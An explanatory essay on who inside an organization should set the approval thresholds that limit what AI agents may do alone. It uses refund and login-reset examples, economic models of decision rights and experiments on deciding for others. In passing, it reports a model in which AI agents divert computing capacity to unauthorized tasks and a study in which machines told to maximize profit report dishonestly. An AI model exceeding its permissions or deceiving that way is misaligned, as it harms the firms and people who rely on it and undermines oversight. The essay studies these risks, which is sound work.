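# Who inside an organization should set the autonomy thresholds for AI agents

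## What an autonomy threshold is and who has a stake in it

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that works towards a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as looking up a record, sending a message, changing a file or moving money. An organization that deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's prior approval. The agent's autonomy threshold is the limit up to which it may act without that approval, defined by amount, reversibility, error rate or type of action. The people who benefit from a permissive threshold are often not the ones who bear the consequences when the agent gets something wrong.

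Customer service refunds are an ordinary case. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and uses refunds as a recurring example. Suppose an online retailer sets its refund agent's threshold at $100. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent finds the order, checks the returns policy and pays back $40. When another customer asks for $400 back for a chair, the agent prepares the refund and queues it for a supervisor to approve or reject.

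Limits like this are older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Approve check and credit card refunds*, an archived help page for business software from the early 2010s, describes a call-center setting that sends every refund above a chosen amount to a queue for manual approval. Similar limits now apply to AI agents, which can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone checks.

### Forms a threshold takes

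The simplest autonomy threshold is a spending cap. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how a business that uses the payments company can require a second person's approval for refunds above a given amount, for actions that come from an agent's access key, or when requests arrive faster than a given rate. The rate condition matters because a cap limits only the size of each refund. With a $100 cap and nothing else, a thousand mistaken refunds of $90 would cost the retailer $90,000 without any of them reaching a supervisor.

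A second form of threshold depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Applied strictly, that rule would set the refund agent's cap at zero, since a refund is a payment. But the framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount. A company therefore can't derive its cap from the principle and has to choose the amount itself.

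Access permissions take effect earlier. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions make possible) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). An agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund of any size, whatever its instructions. IMDA prefers hard limits like this to written instructions not to use a tool. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) also treats these matters separately. It scores agents on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reach across systems and reversibility, and a high score on any one puts the agent in the top risk tier.

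A confidence cut-off lets a system act alone only when its confidence that it has the case right is high enough. eesel AI's *AI refund automation for ecommerce* recommends automatic refunds only when the software finds the order, the request falls inside the return window and the amount is under the limit. Even then, a low-confidence case goes to a person. This is a vendor's blog post, so it is a weak source on how well the method works. A weakness of confidence cut-offs is that the system itself produces the score that determines whether anyone checks its work.

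Companies mix these forms. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT ticket by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It set no monetary limits. Its agent now closes about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

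### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It names five levels after the user's role, from least to most autonomous. An *operator* plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and direction while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

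The refund agent with a $100 cap sits at the approver level, where Feng and colleagues see a danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" by people who have stopped paying attention. The agent also doesn't quite fit their scheme, because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, while the person who approves is a supervisor the customer never meets. The five roles describe how closely a person works with an agent, but don't specify which person that is or who chose the level.

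On that second point, the paper treats autonomy as "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability, that the agent's developers make. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of engineers at ExxonMobil, instead assigns the decision to the organization that deploys the agent. It starts from an analogy with employees, who may be able to do a task and still need approval before doing it. It rates agents on two scales, one for what the agent can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the organization allows it to do (A1 to A5).

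| Allowed level | What the agent may do | Capability it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Perform one bounded task when a person calls it | C1: return results on request |
| A2, "instructions on" | Advise, while people carry out every action | C2: reason well enough to help people decide |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out multi-step work under supervision; each action needs approval, a way back or some other mitigation | C3: plan and use tools on tasks that people define |
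| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of single steps, even where actions are irreversible | C4: plan and complete open-ended work from a goal |
| A5, "mind off" | Make and execute decisions within policies that people authorized beforehand | C5: run whole operations, monitoring and adapting |

In this scheme, an agent's capability only limits how much autonomy it can have. A C4 agent may run at A4 or any lower level, and ExxonMobil itself runs a C4 data agent at A3. Feng and colleagues link capability and autonomy more loosely, since they allow for a weak agent that runs unsupervised on simple, well-defined work.

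The refund agent issues refunds below the cap without anyone's approval, and the money is hard to get back once paid. The agent is at A3 if the retailer judges that the cap and a later audit count as mitigation, and at A4 if it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues want much stronger justification for A4.

The threshold is therefore an organizational choice and not a property of the model. The retailer can raise its cap from $100 to $500 without changing the software. The model's accuracy does affect whether that would be wise, because a less accurate model will make more mistakes under any cap. But the retailer can use a measured error rate of 2% only to work out how many refunds will go wrong, not how much loss is acceptable or who should absorb it. Zheng and colleagues say that no agent should operate above the level of accountability that the organization is prepared to accept.

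Usage data weakly support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of the coding agent Claude Code by its developer, Anthropic. The longest stretches of work without human input nearly doubled in about three months, to more than 45 minutes, and the rise was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, each release should have brought a jump. Anthropic's explanation includes growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and steady changes to the product. However, how long an agent works is only a rough proxy for how much it is permitted to do, and these were the longest sessions.

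### Who gains and who pays

An agent's *sponsor* is the person or unit that buys or champions it and gets the credit for its gains. A *risk-bearer* is anyone inside or outside the organization who loses money, has to do repair work, takes blame or is harmed when the agent fails. A sponsor may or may not also be a risk-bearer. The table shows how people in each position around the agent usually want the threshold set in the refund case, though contracts and bonus schemes can change this.

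| Party | What it gains from more autonomy | What it loses from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, say the head of digital service | Savings to report, credit, a larger budget | Reputation, perhaps the project; the money may come out of another unit's budget |
| Vendor of the agent | More usage and revenue, a success story for the next sale | Trust or the contract; damages only as far as the contract and the law provide |
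| Operating team that runs returns | A shorter queue, a lower cost per case | Wrong refunds on its books, hours of reconciliation |
| Frontline staff | Fewer routine tickets | Angry callers, repair work, blame for what they approved |
| Security and risk staff | Little, beyond fewer requests to review | Incident work, blame for having let the agent through |
| Executives and board | Lower costs across the company | The company's losses, legal and public accountability |
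| Customers and other outsiders | Faster answers | Money, private data, time spent contesting an error |

The sponsor's gains are easy to count. Dayos, for example, could report that its ticketing agent saved $121,000 a year in license fees by replacing other software. The time spent on repair work is rarely reported as a single figure because it is spread across many people.

Risk-bearers do not all want the same threshold either. Security and risk staff share the blame for a failure but get almost none of the credit for a success, so they have a reason to set the threshold too low, just as the sponsor has a reason to set it too high. Frontline staff have mixed interests, because a more autonomous agent spares them dull work but may eventually replace them. If the agent has less autonomy, they have to approve its actions. IMDA advises companies to track how often approvers overrule the agent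 and how long they take to respond, since rare overrides and quick responses may mean that nobody is really checking. A clerk with three hundred refunds to review could look negligent on both measures because of the workload.

The spending cap does not protect customers. It catches refunds that are too large, but when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, no money moves, so the case never reaches the queue and the customer bears the whole loss. To guard against this, a retailer would need a different threshold, such as having a person review every refusal, which would cost it money, whereas the cap saves it money. The choice of what a threshold measures therefore favors some parties over others even before anyone sets the number.

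*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) classifies people affected by a risk by whether they are exposed to it, benefit from it or decide about it. One person can hold several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. With AI agents, the main concern is a person who benefits from the risk and decides about it but is not exposed to it.

Formal risk management adds another role, the *risk owner*. The Australian Department of Finance's *Glossary terms*, a reference list for government bodies, defines this as a person "with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces a similar definition from ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary standard. Neither definition requires the owner to lose anything if the risk occurs. The retailer could satisfy both by naming its head of digital service as risk owner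 for the refund agent, even if the wrong refunds were charged to the returns team. The Australian Department of Finance also uses the term *shared risk* for a risk that has no single owner and exposes more than one entity. It wrote the term for dealings between entities, but the refund agent would fit it well.

### Four acts in one decision

A *decision right* is the recognized authority to make a given decision, here to set, loosen or tighten a threshold. Such rights also matter to people who don't hold them. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* treats authority as the right to make decisions that impose costs or benefits on others in the organization. "Setting" a threshold covers four separate acts, which different people can perform.

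The sponsor or the vendor often proposes the figure, since they have the pilot results and want to use them. Whoever approves it is, in risk management terms, accepting the risk that comes with it. Someone later changes the figure in use, and someone answers for the result when refunds go wrong.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) studies how organizations survive when the people who make decisions do not bear most of the financial effects. It similarly divides decision-making into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Proposing a threshold is initiation and approving it is ratification. The list has no separate step for changing a threshold already in use. Such a change ought to start again at initiation, but with an agent it may take one edit on a settings page, so one person can initiate, ratify and implement it in under a minute.

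This third act is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the finance department approved the $100 cap in March. By May the queue is two days long, and a team leader with administrator rights raises the cap to $300 to clear it. The cap that finance approved no longer applies, although nobody overruled finance. Software may or may not prevent this. By default, only administrators can create or edit Stripe's approval rules. A business can require a second person to approve changes to the rules, and nobody can approve their own request. Stripe also supplies default rules that hold an agent's refunds for approval, and the business can change or delete these rules.

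Thresholds can also drift without any change to company rules when the person working with the agent controls the setting. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic data on Claude Code in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Some loosening is intended. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but its guide doesn't specify whose confidence counts.

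Finally, different people can answer for the result in different ways. The risk owner explains the failure and may take the formal blame, while the risk-bearers suffer the consequences. PwC Singapore, another of the case studies, uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Its "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use, the technology risk team assesses and advises, and staff must check the drafts before using them. IMDA holds that, for agents generally, the organizations that deploy them and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what they do. At the retailer, that could mean the board, the head of digital service, or the clerk who clicked "approve".

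## What economic theory says about who should decide

Suppose the retailer's agent can also reset the login of a customer who says they are locked out. A supervisor's approval costs $4 in working time. If the agent lets a thief into the account, the retailer loses $2,000 in stolen goods and repair work. Whether the agent should act alone depends on how often it would make that mistake. People's answers also depend on how much of each cost they bear themselves.

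### The threshold each decider would choose

Skipping approval saves *b* per action, but the action fails with probability *p*, and a failure costs *L*. The organization gains on average as long as the expected loss, *pL*, is smaller than *b*, which means *p* must be below *b*/*L*. In the login case, that threshold is $4 divided by $2,000, or 0.2%, which is one bad reset in 500.

The person who sets the threshold rarely gets the whole saving or bears the whole loss. Someone who receives a share β of the saving and bears a share *s* of the loss gains whenever *psL* is smaller than β*b*, so they will accept any *p* below β*b*/(*sL*), which is the organization's threshold multiplied by β/*s*. This assumes that people count only their own share, which laboratory experiments can test.

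| Decider | Share of saving (β) | Share of loss (*s*) | β/*s* | Highest failure rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organization as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| Sponsor, say the head of digital service | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.6% (about 1 in 60) |
| Risk-bearer, say the fraud desk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 | about 0.022% (1 in 4,500) |
| Someone with a small, equal share of both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |

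At a 1% failure rate, 10,000 unapproved resets would save the retailer $40,000 but cost it $200,000. The sponsor would still leave the agent running, because it would receive $32,000 of the savings and bear only $20,000 of the losses, for a gain of $12,000. At a 0.1% failure rate, the same resets would save $40,000 and cost only $20,000, but the fraud desk would stop them because it would receive $4,000 of the savings and bear $18,000 of the losses. If the fraud desk received none of the savings, it would reject any action that could fail.

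Sponsors therefore set thresholds too high, and risk-bearers set them too low. Moving the decision from the sponsor to the fraud desk would replace a threshold eight times too high with one nine times too low. Whoever decides will choose well if their share of the gains equals their share of the losses, however small those shares are.

Being too lenient can cost far more than being too strict. Being too strict wastes at most $4 per action, the price of an unnecessary approval. At the sponsor's limit of 1.6%, each reset loses $32 on average to save $4. A company that has to choose between these two deciders and knows little about the failure rate therefore has a reason to prefer the strict one. That reason is weaker if the agent is quite reliable, because the company then pays for thousands of unnecessary approvals.

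The same arithmetic gives a spending cap. When the agent pays a refund it shouldn't, the loss is roughly the amount of the refund. With a 2% error rate and a $4 review, the break-even refund is $200. The sponsor in the table would set the cap at $1,600 and the risk-bearer at about $22.

All of these figures hold only if the supervisor catches every error. If the supervisor catches only half, approval is worth half as much, and the break-even failure rate for resets doubles to 0.4%. If supervisors approve everything unread, each approval still costs $4 but prevents no errors.

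If the thief also uses details from the account to take $2,000 from the customer elsewhere, the full cost of a failure is $4,000 and the right threshold is 0.1%. The retailer's own optimum is still 0.2%, because it doesn't pay the other $2,000 unless the law or its customers make it. Even a manager with balanced shares would therefore be too lax by a factor of two. The sponsor would be too lax by a factor of 16, and the fraud desk would be too strict by a factor of 4.5.

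*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models harm that falls outside the firm across a whole economy. In the model, AI agents divert some computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, and total diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits all firms. Each investor accounts for its own exposure to that loss but takes the probability as given, so firms can install too much AI capacity. In a two-sector example, however, price effects reverse this result and one sector invests too little. Pinter also finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, but more verification alone may not.

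### Who knows enough to decide

A decider with balanced shares still has to know *b*, *p* and *L*. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) call knowledge "general" if it is easy to transfer and "specific" if it is hard to transfer. A company can pass the knowledge to whoever decides, or let those who already have it make the decision.

Giving the decision to people lower in the hierarchy usually improves the information behind it but lets their own aims influence it more. The resulting costs, which Jensen and Meckling call *agency costs*, include what the company spends on incentives and controls and the losses that remain despite them. The decision is best made at the level where moving it one more step down would add as much in agency costs as it would save in costs from poor information. Even at that level, poor information and people's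 own aims will still cause some bad decisions.

A measured error rate is general knowledge, since the sponsor can put it in an email. Knowledge of a failure's consequences is more often specific. The fraud desk may know that thieves ask for a reset just before a holiday weekend, or that a stolen account takes three departments to repair. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody knows beforehand which fact will be crucial, so someone would have to pass on everything, even though afterward it often looks as if the crucial fact could have been passed on easily. This favors having someone who works close to the repairs set the threshold. Jensen and Meckling also give a reason to place some decisions higher up, which is that a manager's choices can affect other units in ways that the manager's performance measure can't include.

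Information also determines whether the person with the right to decide actually controls the decision. "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. If the superior becomes informed, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly, and so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

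If a risk committee has the right to approve every threshold but investigates only one proposal in five, sponsors who always know their own agents well effectively decide the other 80%. In the model, subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or more numerous, and when decisions are urgent. Requiring several superiors to agree before they intervene also favors the sponsor. To give risk-bearers a real say, a company therefore has to give them time and access to the agent's logs as well as the right to approve thresholds.

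Aghion and Tirole mention an exception that matters for vetoes. The superior rubber-stamps proposals only if she prefers an unknown proposal to no project. If some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and the subordinate can prove which ones, she can withhold approval until she sees the proof. A fraud desk is in this position because it can accept the current threshold. It can refuse to raise the threshold until the sponsor produces the failure data, even if it understands the agent less well than the sponsor does.

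Control by the superior has drawbacks too. The more she interferes, the less effort the subordinate puts into finding good projects. When their aims differ greatly, he may also keep information from her, because she would use it to overrule him. For example, a sponsor who expects a veto may share less of what he learned from the pilot. Delegating formal authority removes both problems, but the superior loses control over the choice.

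Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between these two, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior can later stop the project at some cost, which she does only when the loss is large. For an AI agent, this would mean that the sponsor can loosen the threshold, while the risk-bearer audits the results and can tighten it again. This arrangement works badly for irreversible actions, for which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also calls for stricter controls.

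*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a superior does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. By this reasoning, a sponsor should set the threshold early on, when few others understand the agent, provided that the sponsor's shares are reasonably balanced. The argument for leaving the decision with the sponsor weakens as logs accumulate and others learn how the agent performs.

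A sponsor who would accept eight times the right failure rate may well be the extreme case in which a veto helps. Dessein measures conflict differently, so the factor of eight doesn't translate directly into his terms. His model assumes a continuous range of actions and symmetric losses. *Accept or Reject*, which models yes-or-no decisions, reaches a contrasting result. A threshold is a continuous choice, but the losses from setting it too high and too low are unequal, so Dessein's advice against vetoes applies only in part.

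Dessein, like Aghion and Tirole, finds cases for delegating to an intermediary whose interests lie between those of the two parties. For an autonomy threshold, the intermediary could be an executive whose budget receives the savings and pays for the failures.

Savings are also easier to measure than caution. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, a strong bonus for those draws effort away from the rest. This helps explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good output measures. A weekly dashboard shows how many resets were completed without a supervisor, but not the care that prevented a theft. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists prudence and safety margins among the qualities that are hard to put in a contract, and notes that organizations use fixed rules and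 escalation routines instead. If someone earns a bonus for resolved tickets, the company should therefore either have someone else set the threshold or weaken the bonus.

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, argues that accident costs should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the accidents at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the accidents. In the login case, if a ten-cent automatic text message to the phone number on file would stop most thefts, the cheapest cost avoider would be the team that runs the login system, rather than the sponsor or the fraud desk.

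Sometimes the vendor is best placed to prevent a loss. Park points out that vendors fix part of a model's behavior in training, and that customers can't change this part with prompts or workflow design. A retailer using the model can then only set its threshold around a weakness that the vendor could have removed. Since customers can do almost nothing about the weakness itself, Calabresi's principle implies that they should bear little of the loss it causes.

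### Workers who hand over too much

In two formal models from 2026, the problem comes from the worker who uses the AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a worker can do a task personally, which takes effort, or delegate it to the AI without checking the answer. The organization wants the worker to delegate only when the expected value to the organization is at least zero. The worker also counts the effort saved, and so delegates some tasks on which the organization loses. Gans proves that this happens over some range of AI quality whenever doing the task takes any effort. If saving that effort is worth a quarter as much as an error-free answer, the worker tolerates an average error 25% above the organization's limit.

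This distortion adds a private gain to the worker's side of the calculation, however the company divides savings and losses. For example, a clerk might get no credit for the retailer's savings but avoid $1 worth of tedious checking on each reset. If the clerk bears 2% of a $2,000 loss, or $40, the clerk gains by skipping the check whenever the failure rate is below 2.5%, which is an even laxer threshold than the sponsor's.

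*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the choice of how carefully to check delegated work. A worker decides how much to delegate and how much effort to spend on verification, weighing the personal benefit from success and loss from failure against the work involved. The institution has its own stakes in the outcome and gives the worker's effort only partial weight. The main assumption is that the institution values success more, relative to that effort, than the worker does. Checking more carefully catches more errors, but it takes more effort and the gains diminish.

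Their first main result is that workers fall into three groups: those who do the task by hand, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. The switch between doing and delegating is abrupt, so a small change in a worker's skill or in the AI can change behavior completely. A second theorem shows that, for a given cost of doing the work by hand, the institution gains from AI when workers check reliably enough and loses when they delegate with weaker checking. A third shows that some workers who met the institution's standard before AI fall below it afterwards, while good checkers who used to miss it can now meet it. The workers in the model are fully rational and know how good the AI is.

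The paper's default numbers illustrate this. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker gives it. If a worker can't check the AI's output at all and values the effort of doing the task at 2 units, delegating lowers the worker's expected benefit from success by 1.4 units but saves 2 units of effort, a net gain of 0.6. The institution loses 2.6 units of expected benefit and values the saved effort at only 0.6, so it is 2 units worse off.

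Improving the AI can leave the institution worse off. A worker who would save only 1 unit of effort by delegating would do the task by hand at first, because delegation would also bring a loss of 1.4. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 and delegation becomes worthwhile for the worker. The institution is then 1 unit worse off than before the improvement.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to records of a clinician who read chest X-rays for 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases (44.7%) alone and on 15 (39.5%) with the AI, in about a third less time. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

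Neither model includes a sponsor who profits from a permissive threshold. Huang and colleagues treat the institution as one actor with one set of stakes. Gans describes a mistake buyers can make, but it comes from relying on benchmarks. He compares the AI to a bridge with one 2-meter span and one 8-meter span. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average they experience is 6.8 meters. Similarly, users spend more of their time in the AI's weak areas than a benchmark average suggests. An organization that buys based on the benchmark can therefore adopt a system that leaves its workers worse off.

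These models show why letting risk-bearers set the threshold may not be enough, though they don't establish that sponsors set it too high. If clerks can approve without looking, the reset agent will effectively run without a threshold, whoever set it. One remedy Huang and colleagues analyze is to reward checking itself where the institution can observe it. This widens the range of workers who delegate and verify.

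### Moving the decision or moving the cost

A company can give the decision to someone whose shares of the savings and losses are more balanced, or it can change the shares of whoever already decides. In the login case, the sponsor's unit gets 80% of the saving and bears $200 of each $2,000 loss. Charging the unit another $1,400 internally per failure would raise its share of the loss to 80% as well and lower its preferred threshold from 1.6% to 0.2%. To account for the customer's $2,000 loss too, the unit's total cost per failure would have to be $3,200. The decision would stay with the people who know the software, and they would have a reason to find out what failures cost.

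The company could also credit the fraud desk with 90% of the savings, to match its share of the losses, or have the two units decide together. The units jointly hold 90% of the savings and all of the losses, so the threshold that maximized their combined result would be 0.18%, close to the right one. But they will agree on it only if the sponsor can compensate the fraud desk, for instance by paying for an extra investigator. Without compensation, the threshold would be the fraud desk's preferred 0.022% if each unit had a veto, or the sponsor's preferred 1.6% if either could approve alone.

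Companies use substitutes such as internal charges because managers can't sell their decision rights. Jensen and Meckling explain that an owner who makes a bad decision about an asset loses money because the asset would sell for less, while a manager is judged only by the performance measures the firm has designed. A manager who has to minimize cost per unit will tend to cut quality unless superiors can observe it easily. A sponsor measured on cost per reset has the same incentive, and a charge for failures makes the measure partly reflect quality.

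Putting a manager's own bonus at risk makes the cost of a failure more personal, but only up to a point. Fama and Jensen note that most people in an organization work for fixed pay or for pay tied to specific measures, while those with a claim on what is left over bear the remaining risk. Employees accept such contracts partly because they can't spread risk as shareholders can. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that effective incentives often force people to carry risk they don't want, so a nervous manager might set the threshold too low despite having balanced shares. The manager's loss is also limited to the bonus. Once a failure has wiped out a $10,000 bonus, a loss of $1 million costs the manager no more than a loss of $50,000.

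Small, equal shares of the losses and savings give someone enough reason to choose the right threshold when everyone knows *p*, but not enough to find *p* out. Someone who bears 5% of the losses and gets 5% of the savings has only a twentieth of the organization's reason to investigate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates Bengt Holmström's 1982 result that when nobody can observe team members' efforts and their shares must add up to the whole, generally no way of dividing the team's output gets everyone to put in the efficient effort. Splitting a failure charge among the sponsor, the operating team and the fraud desk therefore leaves each with too little reason to prevent the next failure.

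Rewards for accuracy have a similar weakness. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer whose effort changes the outcome only when the AI has made an error. If pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the reward for a correct result has to be about ten times as large to get reviewers to check as carefully.

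### Unknown failure rates and rare losses

The calculation so far has treated *p* as known, but a company usually has to estimate it from a pilot, and a failure rate of 0.2% is hard to confirm. If an agent completes *n* independent actions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The organization would need about 1,500 clean resets to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.2%. The sponsor, who accepts 1.6%, would be satisfied after about 190, and the fraud desk would want 13,500. Unequal shares therefore also affect how much evidence people demand before loosening a threshold.

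Even a long pilot helps only if later cases resemble it. Thieves adapt, and a vendor's update may change the agent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence comes in, instead of fixing it in advance. But someone still has to enter the losses a failure would cause, and a sponsor who counts only their own losses will get the same threshold they would have chosen themselves.

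Gans shows that users who delegate only where they already believe the AI is safe may never discover that it has improved elsewhere. This is a drawback of giving the decision to someone who bears the risk and sets strict thresholds. The drawback is smaller when the agent prepares actions for approval, because the company can then compare the agent's proposals with the supervisors' decisions.

Rare, large losses are harder still. If a failure costs $2 million instead of $2,000, the break-even rate falls to one in 500,000. At 10,000 actions a year, an agent exactly at that rate would fail about once in 50 years, so a sponsor who stays in the job for three years has roughly a 6% chance of seeing a failure. In the other 94% of cases, the sponsor would face no charge or bonus deduction. No pilot of realistic length could measure the rate, either. The expected-value rule itself becomes doubtful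 if one failure could bankrupt the company, or if the same error hits thousands of accounts before anyone notices. In such cases, a fixed limit or a veto is more useful than a price.

Finally, companies can rarely measure β and *s*. The sponsor's gain includes a possible promotion, and the fraud desk's loss includes blame and late evenings. If the accounts record only half of the loss from a failure, a sponsor charged 80% of the recorded loss will still choose a threshold of 0.4%, twice the right one. Giving the fraud desk a say doesn't require this measurement, because its staff know how much a bad week hurts them even if no one has quantified it.

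## What experiments show about deciding when others bear the loss

Economists and psychologists have tested the assumption that people who decide for others consider only their own gains and losses, mostly in experiments with small sums of money and participants who never meet. The results only partly support it. People are not generally careless with other people's money, but many become careless when their own pay rewards them for taking risks with it.

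### Risking other people's money

In a typical experiment, participants choose between a safe payment and a gamble, either for themselves or for a stranger who receives the outcome. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, combined 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed studies that disagreed, with some finding strong shifts towards risk and others finding none. Their meta-analysis found that any average difference is very small.

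Batteux and colleagues found that results varied a good deal around the average, depending on the subject of the decision and on whether the experimenters framed it as a gain or a loss. In medical choices, for instance, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves. Still, the averages are mildly reassuring about deciders with no stake in an AI agent, such as a risk committee whose budget the agent never touches. Its members would probably be about as careful with the fraud desk's money as with their own.

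In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) found that people took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but chose the same for both when no loss was possible. Their large experiment used real payments and participants drawn at random from the Danish population. They attribute the extra risk-taking to people feeling less emotion about someone else's loss, which weakens loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

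Autonomy thresholds are mostly about possible losses, so this result applies to them. But it doesn't imply that someone who won't bear the losses chooses worse. If loss aversion is a bias, people who suffer the losses may set a threshold even stricter than their share of those losses would justify, and someone at a distance may come closer to the organization's optimum.

Pay has a clearer effect. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) gave some deciders hedged contracts, which rewarded them for exposing others to more risk, and put other deciders into tournaments, where pay depended on outdoing rivals. Both groups responded strongly, taking more risk on behalf of others than deciders without such incentives. The published version describes them as responding "without much apparent concern for stakeholders". The sample was large and varied, so the result doesn't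 depend on the kind of person who goes into finance.

More altruistic participants responded less, which suggests that the purely selfish sponsor of economic theory is an upper limit. In the login case, a sponsor who weighted colleagues' gains and losses half as much as their own would accept a failure rate of about 0.33%, compared with 1.6% for a selfish sponsor and 0.2% for the organization.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a sponsor rarely knows the odds and has to work with the fraud desk again next week, which may encourage restraint. But a promotion is worth far more than an experimental payment. The experiments therefore show which way a sponsor's incentives push the threshold, but not how far.

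### Letting a machine do the cheating

With an AI agent, the person who decides also doesn't carry out the risky action. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this distance makes people more willing to profit at someone else's expense in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first study, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

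| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote down which number the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose an example dataset to train the machine: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with the datasets and the dial, because people could profit without spelling out what the machine should do. They had not expected the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules. The dial had five settings between its extremes, which made slight dishonesty easy, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of the categories. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and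 about half did. The delegators' honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study, though this comparison is weaker because they chose to delegate.

Telling an agent to "resolve as many tickets as possible" is similar to setting the dial towards profit. A $100 refund cap is closer to a written rule, since somebody has to state what the agent may do. The experiment gives companies a reason to prefer explicit thresholds to general goals, whoever sets them. However, Köbis and colleagues measured willingness to cheat, and a sponsor can choose a lax threshold without being dishonest. A manager who would never falsify a report may still worry little about another department's losses.

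In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, but there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. In a fourth study, participants earned money and then declared it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so a charity bore the loss from cheating. On average, they intended machines to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

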